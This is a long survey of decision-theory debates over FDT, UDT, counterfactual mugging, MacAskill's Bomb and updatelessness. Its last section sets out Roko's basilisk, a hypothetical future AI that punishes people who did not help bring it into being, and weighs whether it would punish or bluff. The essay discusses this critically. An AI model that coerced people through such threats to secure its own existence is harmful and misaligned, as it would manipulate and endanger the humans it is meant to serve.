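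Many people agree that the hitchhiker should pay the $1,000 once she has been rescued from the desert. Fewer agree that the agent should leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent to do so on seeing both boxes full. Yet in both cases a benefit worth $1,000,000 comes first, and it comes only to people who will then give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our intuitions depend too much on how the story is told. That seems right, but it also weakens the support that the hitchhiker case gives FDT, since people may be responding to her gratitude and her promise.

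Followers of CDT and EDT would bind themselves in advance if they could. The argument from precommitment holds that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had, which avoids the effort and foresight that real commitments require. That inference is the argument's weak point, because causal decision theorists already treat binding oneself and refusing a demand as separate acts with different effects.

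Philosophers call this step resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan when one's present preferences favour abandoning it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some defend not reconsidering a plan. Others defend acting on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to a choice against one's preferences, which is close to what FDT requires. An argument of the first kind would help the woman in the desert if she never reconsiders at the cash machine, but it helps less with someone who has reconsidered and can see that paying gains her nothing.

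The second argument is that an evidential decision theorist would pay to avoid information. Before facing the transparent boxes, she would buy a blindfold. If she can see a full box, she will take both, so the predictor leaves it empty, but if she can't see, she will take only one and the predictor fills it. Paying to know less is strange for a rational agent, and under FDT she has no need to. But the harm comes from what someone else expects her to do with the information. A hostage has good reason to want a blindfold, because a kidnapper is more likely to release her if she hasn't seen his face. If she did see him, few people would call her irrational for describing him to the police once she was free.

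Yudkowsky and Soares think both arguments are persuasive because of the third, that FDT makes people better off. With transparent boxes, a policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth about $990,000, and a policy of taking both boxes is worth about $11,000. They suggest that anyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be odd to hide the correct theory of rationality from one's children for fear they would believe it.

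Yudkowsky and Soares object that the usual causal argument for taking both boxes holds the forecast fixed while the act changes, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. Schwarz rejects the comparison. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines a person whose decision procedure leads her to take one box and a predictor who wrongly forecast her choice. This is possible, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time is sometimes wrong.

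The claim about who ends up better off covers only "fair" problems, which do not reward people for how they decide, as the alphabet predictor's does. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness exactly. If someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes whoever acts as the copy does, the original always loses and other people may win, even though the punishment depends only on behaviour. Schwarz adds that a causal decision theorist would call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can no longer affect. FDT does very well on a measure that suits it, but neither side has found a measure that the other must accept.

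### A dollar, a father and a bomb

Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and published his criticisms in 2018. He objected that FDT tells the victim of his one-dollar blackmailer to refuse. A commenter replied in 2022 that an agent following FDT will pay a small enough demand if the blackmailer is fallible. By the rule above, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the agent refuses to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz accepted the point about fallibility but answered that his objection needs only one case in which the blackmailer is that reliable. He is right, though such a case is more exotic than "extremely reliable" suggests.

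Schwarz developed a version with smaller sums from another reader's comment. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that she gave him $20 only because she had predicted that FDT would tell him to return the $9, which amused her, and that she would otherwise have given him $10. Fred has the $20 in his wallet, and Alice cannot take it. Under FDT, he compares keeping $11 with having received only $10, so he returns the $9. The case has the same structure as the transparent boxes but without the million dollars, and it makes FDT's advice look much less shrewd.

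Schwarz also objects that an FDT agent must consider what would follow if FDT in general gave a different answer, not just what would follow from her own dispositions. He imagines a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. The man has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so under FDT he has children. Under CDT he would live happily without them.

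The same commenter replied that the father cannot have faced the same choice, because the son's existence depends on the choice and nothing in the story makes the father's depend on it. Schwarz answered that the son only needs reason to believe that the choices were the same. The commenter's objection does show that an FDT agent would have to find out whether the father's reasoning was linked to the son's. If it was not, the son is free to remain childless.

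The best-known case against FDT is the philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb, from his 2019 post *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box if she predicted that the agent would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in either box. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will ever learn which box was taken.

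MacAskill thinks it obvious that she should pay the $100. But suppose that she values her life at $10 million, and compare the two policies by the prior:

Take the left box: 10⁻²⁴ × $10 million = a hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar

Take the right box: $100

Under FDT, she takes the left box and burns to death. She would pay the $100 only if she valued her life at more than 10²⁶ dollars.

Before the prediction, the policy of taking the left box carries far less risk than crossing a road, and nobody would pay $100 to avoid that much danger once. Defenders of FDT add that almost no one with this policy ever sees a bomb, so the example is about the one unlucky person in a trillion trillion. But MacAskill was asking what that person should do. She can see the bomb, and it helps her little that people with the same policy generally find the box empty.

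Some defenders say that the agent cannot be sure she is the real person facing the choice. In a passage quoted under Schwarz's review, a LessWrong user called dxu argues that someone who seems to face blackmail may be only a hypothetical version of herself, whose reaction determines what happens to the real one. Soares and Fallenstein say, more cautiously, that a policy-choosing agent acts *as if* she could not tell a real observation from the blackmailer's forecast of it. Schwarz replies that he is certain he is real. The doubt would make sense if the predictor ran conscious simulations, but then a causal decision theorist would also have a reason to take the left box. If the predictor used statistics or judgment of character instead, the agent would have no such reason to doubt that she is real, and FDT would still tell her to take the box with the bomb.

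### Supposing the impossible

These objections assume that one can work out what FDT recommends. Suppose that a woman's procedure outputs "refuse". To evaluate paying, she has to ask what would be true if it had output "pay". But a function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so she is asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, which philosophers call a counterpossible question. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that there is no satisfactory way to answer such questions. Their formula requires a map of everything that depends on the procedure's output, and nobody knows how to draw one in general. Difficult cases include a copy written in another programming language and an agent that matches the first one only 80% of the time.

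Soares and Fallenstein describe an attempt to use proofs instead of the map. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a proof that the outcome follows if its procedure outputs a particular policy. In Retro Blackmail, the outcomes are losing nothing, losing $100 million and losing $150 million. Refusing, but not paying, can be proved to lead to no loss, because the researcher's copy of the agent would refuse too. The search ends there, and the agent refuses.

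The method assumes that the agent can check whether a proof exists, and it handles chance poorly. It can also fail in very simple cases, such as evaluating a program that always outputs "low", although "high" would earn 3 and "medium" would earn 2. One can prove that this program doesn't output "medium". In standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so one can also prove that if the program outputs "medium", it earns 3, and the search may then pick "medium" as the best policy. The problem disappears when the search evaluates its own choices, but Soares and Fallenstein doubt that ordinary logical implication captures what we mean when we ask what an agent could have done.

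Schwarz raises the same difficulty against FDT. If anything follows from a false supposition, then supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies that the second box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. He also asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay the same when an agent imagines it giving a different answer to one problem. If they don't, she might choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

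Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false, although it may well be true, and that people can often think about how others predict them. The comparison is partly apt, because an agent who is still deliberating doesn't know her own output, just as a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture holds. But an agent who is unsure of her output can use that uncertainty to work out what to expect if she learned it, which is how evidential decision theorists reason. Soares and Fallenstein themselves worry that conditioning on a procedure's output would bring back many of the difficulties of evidential decision theory.

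Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose something possible, such as that she is the kind of person who refuses. The blackmailer would then have studied a different kind of person and made a different forecast, without any change to arithmetic. This seems enough for ordinary blackmail, and it would let the childless man decide without considering his father. It may not be enough for twins, because supposing that one twin is a different kind of person doesn't obviously change the other. Yudkowsky and Soares would count that as a serious loss, while Schwarz, who thinks the twins should defect anyway, would not.

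### A theory of commitment

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. Decision theory is about which choice is rational, while commitment theory is about how we should bind our future selves, even when following through will be irrational. Everyone agrees that it is good to commit to refusing a blackmailer who can predict your answer. So, Schmied argues, each of us should now make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps this commitment will act as FDT recommends. In the bomb case, she takes the left box out of loyalty to her past self, without having to believe that she can control the past or that burning to death is the rational choice.

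This makes the disagreement smaller than it looked. Schwarz grants that an engineer might do well to build agents who refuse, and a person who commits to refusing is in effect her own engineer. But blackmailers respond to what they expect people to do, so the commitment helps only if it will hold. Schmied compares it to telling oneself in the evening to get up early, which works for some people on some mornings. Schmied says it is an empirical question whether anybody could keep such a resolution with a bomb in front of her.

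In a comment on the post, Schmied calls commitment theory basically a different framing of updatelessness, the first of UDT's two ideas. The framing doesn't settle whether to judge commitments causally or evidentially, and Schmied prefers the evidential version. Schmied also doesn't think one can avoid metaphysics for good. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that includes the post, goes on to argue that the metaphysical claims behind the original theories are true.

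The commitment reading also doesn't cover the cases for which the second idea was needed, because a commitment made today can causally affect only forecasts made later. Schmied replies that hardly anyone has been predicting us closely enough for earlier forecasts to matter. That is a fair answer for humans, but it isn't available to the agent in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher already has the agent's original code.

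## Whether to pay for predecessors and for outcomes one will never see

An agent who refuses to pay a blackmailer usually benefits, because a blackmailer who foresees the refusal leaves her alone. But choosing policies by the prior can also require her to give something up when only a version of her that she knows does not exist would benefit. Someone can accept the advice about blackmail and still object to this sacrifice.

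### A coin that has already landed

Vladimir Nesov posed the standard case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a predictor who never lies, tells a woman that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks her for $100. Paying will bring her nothing. But if the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, provided it predicted that she would pay on tails.

| | Heads | Tails | Average before the toss |
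|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay on tails | gains $10,000 | loses $100 | +$4,950 |
| She would refuse on tails | nothing | nothing | $0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950. After tails, it is worth minus $100.

Nesov rules out the easy ways to escape the conflict. The woman hears about the game and the result at the same time, so she cannot sign a contract beforehand that fines her $1,000 for refusing. She will never meet Omega again. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic and that, if physics has many branching worlds, it lands the same way in nearly all of them. So she can't take comfort in the thought that a double in another branch is collecting the $10,000.

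Despite its name, the case involves no threat, since refusing leaves her where she would have been if Omega had never come. It involves no tiny probability either. She refuses under CDT because paying has no good effects, and under EDT because she already knows the coin landed tails, so paying can't be evidence that it landed heads. Under UDT she pays.

### For and against paying

One commenter under Nesov's post defends paying by considering the moment before Omega speaks. Omega may be about to tell her that the coin landed heads and that she would now have $10,000 if she had been the sort of person who pays. If it did, she would wish she had been. Omega is equally likely to announce heads or tails, so she should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that means paying when the coin lands tails.

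Another commenter offers an everyday version. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would feel that they owe it, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they would also want to keep a friend who does them favours, and nothing in the story suggests that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone unwilling to repay him. A comment under *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 post by the researcher Abram Demski, compares the mugging to losing a bet that nobody can enforce. The bet is a closer analogy, though Nesov's victim, unlike a bettor, never agreed to anything.

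Opponents of paying accept that a refuser would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but they deny that this matters to someone who knows it landed tails. Pointing out that payers do better on average doesn't settle the dispute, because the average includes the $10,000 and the dispute is about whether she should count that money. Opponents also don't think she should act as if she had committed herself to paying. In Newcomb's problem, someone who acts as if she had committed herself finds that the predictor expected it and filled the box. But in the mugging, someone who knows the coin landed tails can discover by refusing that she was never committed, and she would be glad to discover this.

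The charge of circularity is fair, but leaving out the $10,000 also assumes an answer. The strongest reply in favor of paying concerns someone who is thinking about the problem now, before Omega has tossed any coin for her. She isn't missing any information, and she can see that a policy of paying has the higher value. If she could rewrite herself today to pay tomorrow, she should do so by the ordinary standard of expected utility. This is a good reason to be ready to pay in future, but it gives much less reason to pay to someone who first hears of the game after losing the toss.

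Chris Leong and another LessWrong user independently proposed a symmetrical variant, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma, to show that even an agent who cares only about the outcome she actually gets should care about the other side of the coin. Omega asks her for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays her $10,000 if it predicts that she would have paid after the opposite result. An agent who always pays ends up with $9,900, while one who ignores the outcome that didn't happen ends up with nothing. However, the payer in this variant collects the money herself. Paying on heads is also evidence that she would have paid on tails, so evidential decision theory recommends paying even when she knows how the coin landed. The variant therefore gives her no reason to pay when the money would only have gone to someone else.

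### Who gets the benefit

In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski distinguishes all-upside cases from mixed-upside cases. In all-upside cases, an agent who decides from an earlier point of view does better in the situation she is actually in. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the predictor's forecast before choosing, but does better by not using it. In mixed-upside cases, such as Nesov's counterfactual mugging, the gains go to other possible versions of the agent, which she no longer believes exist.

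According to Demski, all-upside advice is also more objective, because it doesn't depend much on the prior. The advice to pay Omega does depend on the prior, since a policy of paying $100 for the chance of $10,000 would lose money on average if heads had a probability below about 1%.

A commenter doubted that the benefit goes to different people in the two kinds of case. He thought the mugging differs because the woman holding the $100 exists whatever she decides, whereas in an all-upside case, deciding differently would mean her present situation had never come about.

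On either description, blackmail can fall on either side of the line, depending on whether the blackmailer makes mistakes. Refusing an infallible blackmailer harms no version of the target. If he makes mistakes, the few refusers he threatens suffer the full damage, while the versions of them he left alone get the benefit. The person facing MacAskill's bomb is in the same position as those few refusers. So anyone who refuses to pay Omega because the benefit goes elsewhere should also hesitate to refuse a blackmailer who has threatened her by mistake.

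### Boxes in the attic

The other agent may have acted long before the decider was born. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a version of Newcomb's problem that he calls "Grandpappy Omega", using a framing that Amanda Askell suggested to him. Omega is the decider's long-dead great-grandfather and only a fairly good predictor, right perhaps 80% of the time. He left the two boxes in the attic of the family estate for her to open on her eighteenth birthday. When she goes up to the attic, she sees the $1,000 through the glass.

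Take the opaque box only: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

Take both boxes: 0.2 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $201,000

The attic case makes Carlsmith more inclined to take both boxes, although on balance he favours taking one. The descendant has seen no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so updating on what she has seen makes no difference. EDT recommends taking one box, and so does UDT if the forecast is linked to her decision. CDT recommends taking both. Judging her policy by its causal effects, even from the day of her birth, would still favour taking both, because her great-grandfather had already made his forecast by then.

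Under FDT, the answer depends on how the predictor made his prediction. If he modelled how she would reason, she takes one box. If he only noticed that greed runs in the family, his prediction depends on her genes, not her decision procedure, so she takes both boxes, just as she would smoke in the lesion case.

Updating begins to matter when she carries the opaque box downstairs and opens it. Carlsmith points out that if it is full, she can still go back to the attic for the $1,000. Fetching the money is no longer evidence about what is in the box, because she has already looked, so EDT now recommends going back, as CDT does. Under UDT she stays downstairs, provided that the forecast covered a second trip, because descendants who would go back mostly find the box empty. She gives up $1,000 to honour an expectation held by a man who died before she was born, but unlike Nesov's victim, she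 has the million.

### A button in the year 2100

Not updating seems generous in Nesov's case, where the agent pays $100 for nothing she will ever see. Benja Fallenstein, co-author of the virus cases, devised a problem in which updating leads to a pointless sacrifice.

You wake up, and Omega tells you that it kidnapped you and some of your friends in 2014 and that it is now 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. If you press it, Omega will slowly torture you and your friends to death. If you don't, you can live out a more or less normal and happy life. Omega adds that either it predicted you would press the button and humanity has gone through an "intelligence explosion", a runaway improvement in machine intelligence, that turned out well, or it predicted you would not and humanity has wiped itself out. In any other case, Omega would have woken you at the same time without giving you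 a button. If humanity is gone, you and your friends are the last people, and Omega won't let you restart it.

When Omega predicts correctly, there are four possible cases:

| | Humanity flourished | Humanity died out |
|---|---|---|
| You would press | you get the button and die by torture | you get no button |
| You would not press | you get no button | you get the button and live normally |

Fallenstein treats the two fates of humanity as equally likely and allows Omega a small probability ε of predicting wrongly. Let L be the value of humanity's survival, on a scale where the torture costs 1. An agent who updates on having the button, and treats pressing as evidence about which fate occurred, compares these values:

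Press: (1 − ε) × L − 1

Don't press: ε × L

L is enormous, so she presses. An agent who judges the two policies by the prior, in the simplified theory that *SUDT* introduces, compares these:

Press: ½ × L − ½

Don't press: ½ × L

She is plainly right to leave the button alone, since humanity's fate is the same in both rows of the table and pressing it would only add the torture.

Fallenstein also considered an agent who keeps her prior but cares only about the worlds in which she is there to decide. This agent still presses the button, because her chance of receiving it is one half under either policy, and leaving out the other worlds therefore does not change how the policies rank.

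Fallenstein concludes that updating is a mistake when a decision affects whether the person making it exists. But the case has the same structure as the letter about termites, with humanity in place of the house. A causal decision theorist can update on the button and still refuse to press it, because pressing would cause only torture. The argument is therefore strong against updating combined with EDT but does not count against updating combined with CDT.

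One commenter asked about a middle position in which the agent cares somewhat less about worlds that do not contain her. If she gave the heads outcome a tenth of its normal weight, she would still pay Omega $100, because the $10,000 prize would count as $1,000. She would refuse if the prize were only $101, while a strict follower of UDT would still pay.

### Which earlier state of knowledge?

All these calculations need a prior. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong post from 2009, asks where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's sum came from. The woman learned that there was a coin and that it had landed tails at the same time, so she never knew the rules of the game without also knowing the result. To get $4,950, one has to construct a state of knowledge she never had by deleting "tails" from what she knows and keeping everything else.

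Carlsmith doubts there is a principled way to do this. If the agent goes back to what she actually believed at some earlier time, she may arrive at a childhood religion she has since rejected. If she goes back further, to a soul waiting to enter some world, it is unclear whether that soul knows any logic, let alone what policy it would choose.

A commenter under Nesov's post showed how much depends on what one deletes. He imagined a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let p be the probability of meeting No-mega, and 1 − p the probability of meeting Omega. Paying is the better policy if

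(1 − p) × $4,950 > p × $10,000

which holds when p is below about 33%. It is tempting to answer that Omega is the one standing here, so No-mega no longer matters. But that answer updates on an observation. If the woman may take account of the fact that she met Omega, she needs some reason not to take account of the fact that the coin landed tails.

Defenders of paying replied that she need not update. Before meeting anyone, she should think she is much more likely to meet an Omega than to meet one while a No-mega is watching. They also argued that a predictor who rewards payers is about as likely as a No-mega. This may be right, but her decision then depends on how common she would have expected various imaginary predictors to be.

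Fallenstein considered a case in which Omega tossed a coin a million years ago and would have made the sky green if it had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever been able to gain by committing to pay. In 2010 Fallenstein took this as a reason to refuse to pay. Fallenstein later favoured paying, because possible people who grew up under a green sky would reason just as we do, and what happens in one world can depend on a prediction about people who exist only in the other.

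Omega can use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether some distant digit of pi is odd. Someone who has never worked out the digit can treat it as a toss-up, and many who would pay after a coin toss would pay here too. But another commenter imagined an Omega that asks for $1 and says it would have paid $100 if the second prime number had been 4. A person would have to forget arithmetic she learned as a child to find that offer attractive. Demski says an agent should be ignorant enough to pay on a hard question but not so ignorant that she fails to understand the problem and acts randomly. He sees no clear line between the two. If the question is whether a very large number is prime, someone has to specify how many of the usual quick tests she may apply before choosing her policy.

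Whether to pay also depends on how Omega picks the statement. If Omega searches for complicated false statements and asks for money because they are false, the deal is bad even for people who can't tell that the statements are false. If Omega's method is equally likely to pick true statements, paying can be part of a policy that does well on average.

A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* mentions a more practical starting point, the prior an agent holds when she changes herself into one that no longer updates. From then on, she pays for coins whose results she didn't know at the time of the change and refuses to pay for the rest. This gives a definite answer and fits the argument from self-modification. But two people with the same values and the same evidence today could have to act differently because one of them made the change a week earlier.

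Schmied wants the commitment to reach further than that. He objects to theories that evaluate a person's dispositions or plans but still update on evidence, because they fail when the coin is deterministic and nobody foresaw the game. Once the coin has landed tails, heads could never have happened, so these theories give it no weight. His commitment theorist instead asks each time what it would have been good to commit to. But she has to answer from a state of knowledge in which heads was still possible, so she again faces the question of which state to choose.

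### The same coin every week

Under UDT, a reasonable prior may not be enough, because evidence doesn't correct a poor starting point as it normally would. Demski's 2024 post shows why with an example. Omega makes its offer and the agent pays. A week later, Omega returns with the same request, based on the same coin toss. In the third week, it explains that it will come back every week forever, and that if the coin had landed heads, it would have brought her $10,000 every week in which it predicted that she would pay on tails.

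Her prior still gives heads a probability of one half, and UDT uses that prior whatever she has observed. Each week's payment therefore looks as good as the first. After 100 weeks she has given Omega $10,000, and she will keep paying as long as it asks.

Several readers were not troubled by this. Over 50 years she would pay about $260,000 for an even chance of $26 million, which sounds like a good bet, and it makes no difference whether Omega collects the money weekly or all at once. They are right if money keeps the same value to her however much she has, as Demski assumes. He conceded that the example convinces only people who already share his unease. The problem is easier to see by comparison with a version in which Omega tosses a new coin each week. The payer would then win about half the time and gain an average of $4,950 a week in her actual life. When the coin never changes, a person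 who started with the wrong prior gets no such return, and nothing she sees can lead her to stop.

Demski thinks a second example is more persuasive. Suppose an agent's prior gives her a 50% chance of being in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they will reward her greatly if her policy is to update everywhere (apart from her response to their own offer). She then finds overwhelming evidence that she is on Earth. Under UDT she still updates as the lizards want, and so refuses every counterfactual mugging on Earth, if their reward is larger than what she would gain by paying.

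An agent who updates can have strange beliefs too. One reader mentioned someone who never eats apples because he thinks God will reward him for it after death. Demski accepted this but argued that UDT is worse off. It has the same problem, and it also lets an agent on Earth be influenced by Lizard World, which she already knows she isn't in, whereas the apple-avoider's God could still turn out to exist. Another reader suggested that for every lizard who rewards updating there might be one who punishes it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the danger but did not expect all such influences to cancel out. An agent needs a broad prior to learn about a world she doesn't yet understand, and a broad prior contains many odd worlds that could influence her in this way.

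He considers letting the agent's prior gradually catch up with what she knows. She would still choose a policy from an earlier state of knowledge, but that state would move forward, so she would eventually take every fact into account. She would pay Omega for a while and then stop, and she would eventually forget about the lizards. *Open-minded updatelessness* describes a related approach, in which she revises her prior when she conceives of new possibilities.

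The drawback of the proposal is that it brings back the inconsistency UDT was supposed to remove. Before the toss, an agent who foresaw that she would stop paying in a year would want to prevent this. Demski, who does not fully endorse the proposal, answers that in 2024 nobody had proved that a follower of UDT would want to remain one either. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, sketches basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT, giving conditions under which agents maintain their properties over time. But even an agent that always followed UDT could have started from a bad prior.

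Demski's better argument is that people do not know which prior they endorse. Suppose someone has narrowed the choice to two priors, and acting on a compromise between them would be disastrous if one is badly wrong. She would want to find out which is right and use it, instead of weighting them equally forever. If so, she has a reason to learn about her prior even if she doesn't update on the coin. This seems right, but it leaves open when she should stop learning and start committing.

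He also suggests treating the policy as a bargain among the agent's hypotheses, which might agree to some sacrifices for one another but not to unlimited ones. That would explain why an agent would pay Omega for a few weeks but not for a lifetime. But in Nesov's case, the heads side has nothing to offer the tails side in return, so a bargain would have to cover many other situations.

### What an unseen extorter would need

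Demski's lizards influence an agent who knows she will never meet them, because she cares what would have happened if she had met them. An extorter could exploit the same concern by threatening a loss instead of promising a reward.

Suppose Bob's prior gives equal probability to this world and to another in which Alice controls $10,000 of his money. She will destroy the money unless she predicts that, in this world, he would give up $100 for some purpose of hers. Bob finds himself in this world.

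Pay: −½ × $100 = −$50

Refuse: −½ × $10,000 = −$5,000

The difference is $4,950, the same as in Nesov's case. If Bob updates, he knows this Alice does not exist, and he keeps his $100. If he follows UDT and takes her threat as given, he pays, and he would pay again every week if the same threat applied to each week.

Bob might instead reason that Alice threatens only people she expects to pay. If so, a policy of refusing would lose him nothing in either world. Nesov's payer could not reason this way, because Omega's offer did not depend on whether she was likely to accept it. Bob's decision therefore depends on whether Alice would also threaten people who would refuse.

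Updating protects him only from an Alice whose existence he has ruled out. If she might live in some distant part of his own universe, he has seen no evidence against her existence, and he and a follower of UDT face the same question about what she would do.

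## Whether an agent with no contact can make a threat that works

Bob may be unable to rule out that Alice exists somewhere, but that alone gives him no reason to pay her. The argument that he should pay needs six premises:

1. Alice exists somewhere Bob cannot reach, or will exist in the future.
2. She can model Bob well enough to know how he responds to the thought of her.
3. Bob can model her well enough to know what she demands and what she will do if he refuses.
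4. She gains by being the kind of agent that punishes refusal.
5. She would carry out the punishment even though Bob has already made his choice.
6. Bob's choice is linked to her policy, so he is more likely to pay if she really would punish him than if she wouldn't.

The easiest premise to grant is that the threatening agent exists. The LessWrong user who imagined an alien torturing simulated copies of its target thought physics might guarantee this. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything possible happens in some branch of reality, so some branch contains that alien. But another branch then contains an alien who will torture the copies unless the target leaves his front door open on a Wednesday night. One of the forum's moderators replied that people should weigh such possibilities by how much of reality they occupy, which may be very little.

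### Roko's version

In Roko's post of July 2010, Alice is a future artificial intelligence. According to LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, the post combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. One was timeless decision theory (a forerunner of FDT), which lets agents cooperate because their decisions are linked. The other was "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal for an AI that would pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress.

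Roko reasoned that a highly moral AI would want to exist as soon as possible. It might therefore have committed itself to punish anyone who knew about the risks of human extinction but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them. He thought it would particularly target people who had considered this argument, because they would be better at simulating its code. People later called the argument Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

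Roko's reasoning applies to any two agents who know each other's source code and live at different times. Suppose Bob lives before Alice. (LessWrong gives them the opposite names.) Alice's code makes her do things Bob likes if he left her a large sum of money, and things he dislikes if he didn't. Bob can read this code before she exists, so if he is certain that someone will one day run it, he seems to have a reason to leave her the money.

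As Rob Bensinger pointed out in his 2015 post *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko was arguing that nobody should ever build an AI of this kind. He did not want anyone to give in to its threats. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the developers' gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side.

Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, wrote an angry reply, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic. Roko had mentioned that the idea gave someone at Yudkowsky's research institute terrible nightmares, and Yudkowsky wanted to spare other readers from them. The ban lasted about five years and drew far more attention to the argument than the post had. Outside writers took the deletion as a sign that LessWrong's users believed Roko. Most users had rejected his argument, but the ban kept them from explaining this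 on the site.

In 2014 Yudkowsky said he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He said he had feared that somebody might repair it, and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. But his 2010 comment had warned that thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail could give them a motive to act, so outsiders had some excuse for misunderstanding him.

### What Alice gains by punishing

The most common objection on LessWrong was that once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier would only waste resources. The objection holds under CDT, because punishing Bob now cannot cause him to have paid. It also holds under EDT if Alice already knows that he refused, because punishing him can no longer be evidence that he paid. To punish him anyway, she has to evaluate her policy as a whole, as if Bob had not yet chosen.

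It is not obvious how Alice would come to reason this way. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a causal agent has reason to rewrite itself only to improve dealings that begin afterwards. If Alice starts out as a causal agent, she may adopt a policy of punishing people who later refuse her, but Bob chose before she changed, so punishing him has no good effects even from her new point of view. She would have to weigh linked decisions from the start. Another user thought she might, because a policy of punishing, viewed abstractly enough, could increase the number of worlds in which agents like her exist.

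Ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble with threats that would leave them worse off if carried out, but they can deal with it in public. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes an artificial general intelligence that openly changes what it wants so that others will believe its threats. Alice can also change what she wants, but she cannot show Bob that she has, so he would have to work it out by reasoning alone.

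Even if Bob believes Alice's threat, it may work against her. Roko himself reacted to the argument by opposing building the AI. If most people who understand the threat respond as he did, a policy of punishing makes Alice less likely to exist.

Some defenders of the argument instead try to reduce the resources that punishment would require. One LessWrong user suggests that the AI could punish people in only a small, randomly chosen share of possible worlds. This would take few resources, but it would also make punishment less likely by the same proportion, so the AI would have to threaten a correspondingly worse punishment to have the same influence on Bob.

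### What each must know about the other

In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher has the agent's original source code and sends a message saying what she wants. Alice sends no message, and nobody has source code for a human.

In Roko's version, she may be able to look up what Bob did, because influence still runs forward in time from him to her. But she needs more than a record of his donations, because she gains from her policy only if it is the reason he pays. She also needs to know how he reasoned about her, and in particular whether he could tell a real threat from a bluff.

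Yudkowsky considered this a major obstacle. In 2014 comments quoted by LessWrong, he argued that a blackmailing AI would much prefer that Bob believe in the punishment without the AI having to carry it out. If Bob's belief would be the same either way, punishing him achieves nothing more than bluffing. Suppose Bob's $1,000 is worth $1,000 to Alice and each punishment costs her $500. The table compares a Bob who can barely tell whether she is bluffing with one who can always tell.

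| | Chance he pays if she would punish | Chance he pays if she would bluff | Extra income from really punishing | Average cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob can barely tell | 30% | 29% | $10 | $350 |
| Bob reads her perfectly | 70% | 0% | $700 | $150 |

She should bluff against the first Bob, even though he pays almost a third of the time. Only the second Bob gives her a reason to punish, because he understands her well. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get into the second Bob's position even by trying. He also asked why anyone would try, since success would expose them to a genuine threat.

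A LessWrong user who worried about the argument replied that Bob might not need to understand Alice so well. If paying makes Alice more likely to exist, she may value it at far more than $1,000, and then even a tiny difference in how Bob responds to a threat and to a bluff could be worth the cost. He added that Yudkowsky himself had suggested cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with an alien machine from another universe, which a human could hardly model in detail.

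The calculation changes if the prize is existence, but only if Alice still considers her own existence uncertain when she chooses her policy. The difference in Bob's responses may also be far smaller than 1%, or even zero. One commenter recalls that someone asked Soares whether a superintelligence could push such a probability below one in 10²⁴, and that he said yes without qualification.

The user with the alien scenario hoped to avoid the difficulty by making the extorter less intelligent. He argued that a person cannot simulate a superintelligence but can imagine an alien well enough, and that the alien can use a superintelligence to watch simulated people. Other users objected that nobody knows anything about what aliens want, and that Bob would still have to model the alien thinking about him rather than just picture it making a threat.

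Objections based on what Bob can know apply to humans, but much less to agents that can examine each other's reasoning. One reader of the forum's advice on the subject agreed that extortion between AIs and humans probably does not work, but still worried about dealings between distant agents after people build advanced AI.

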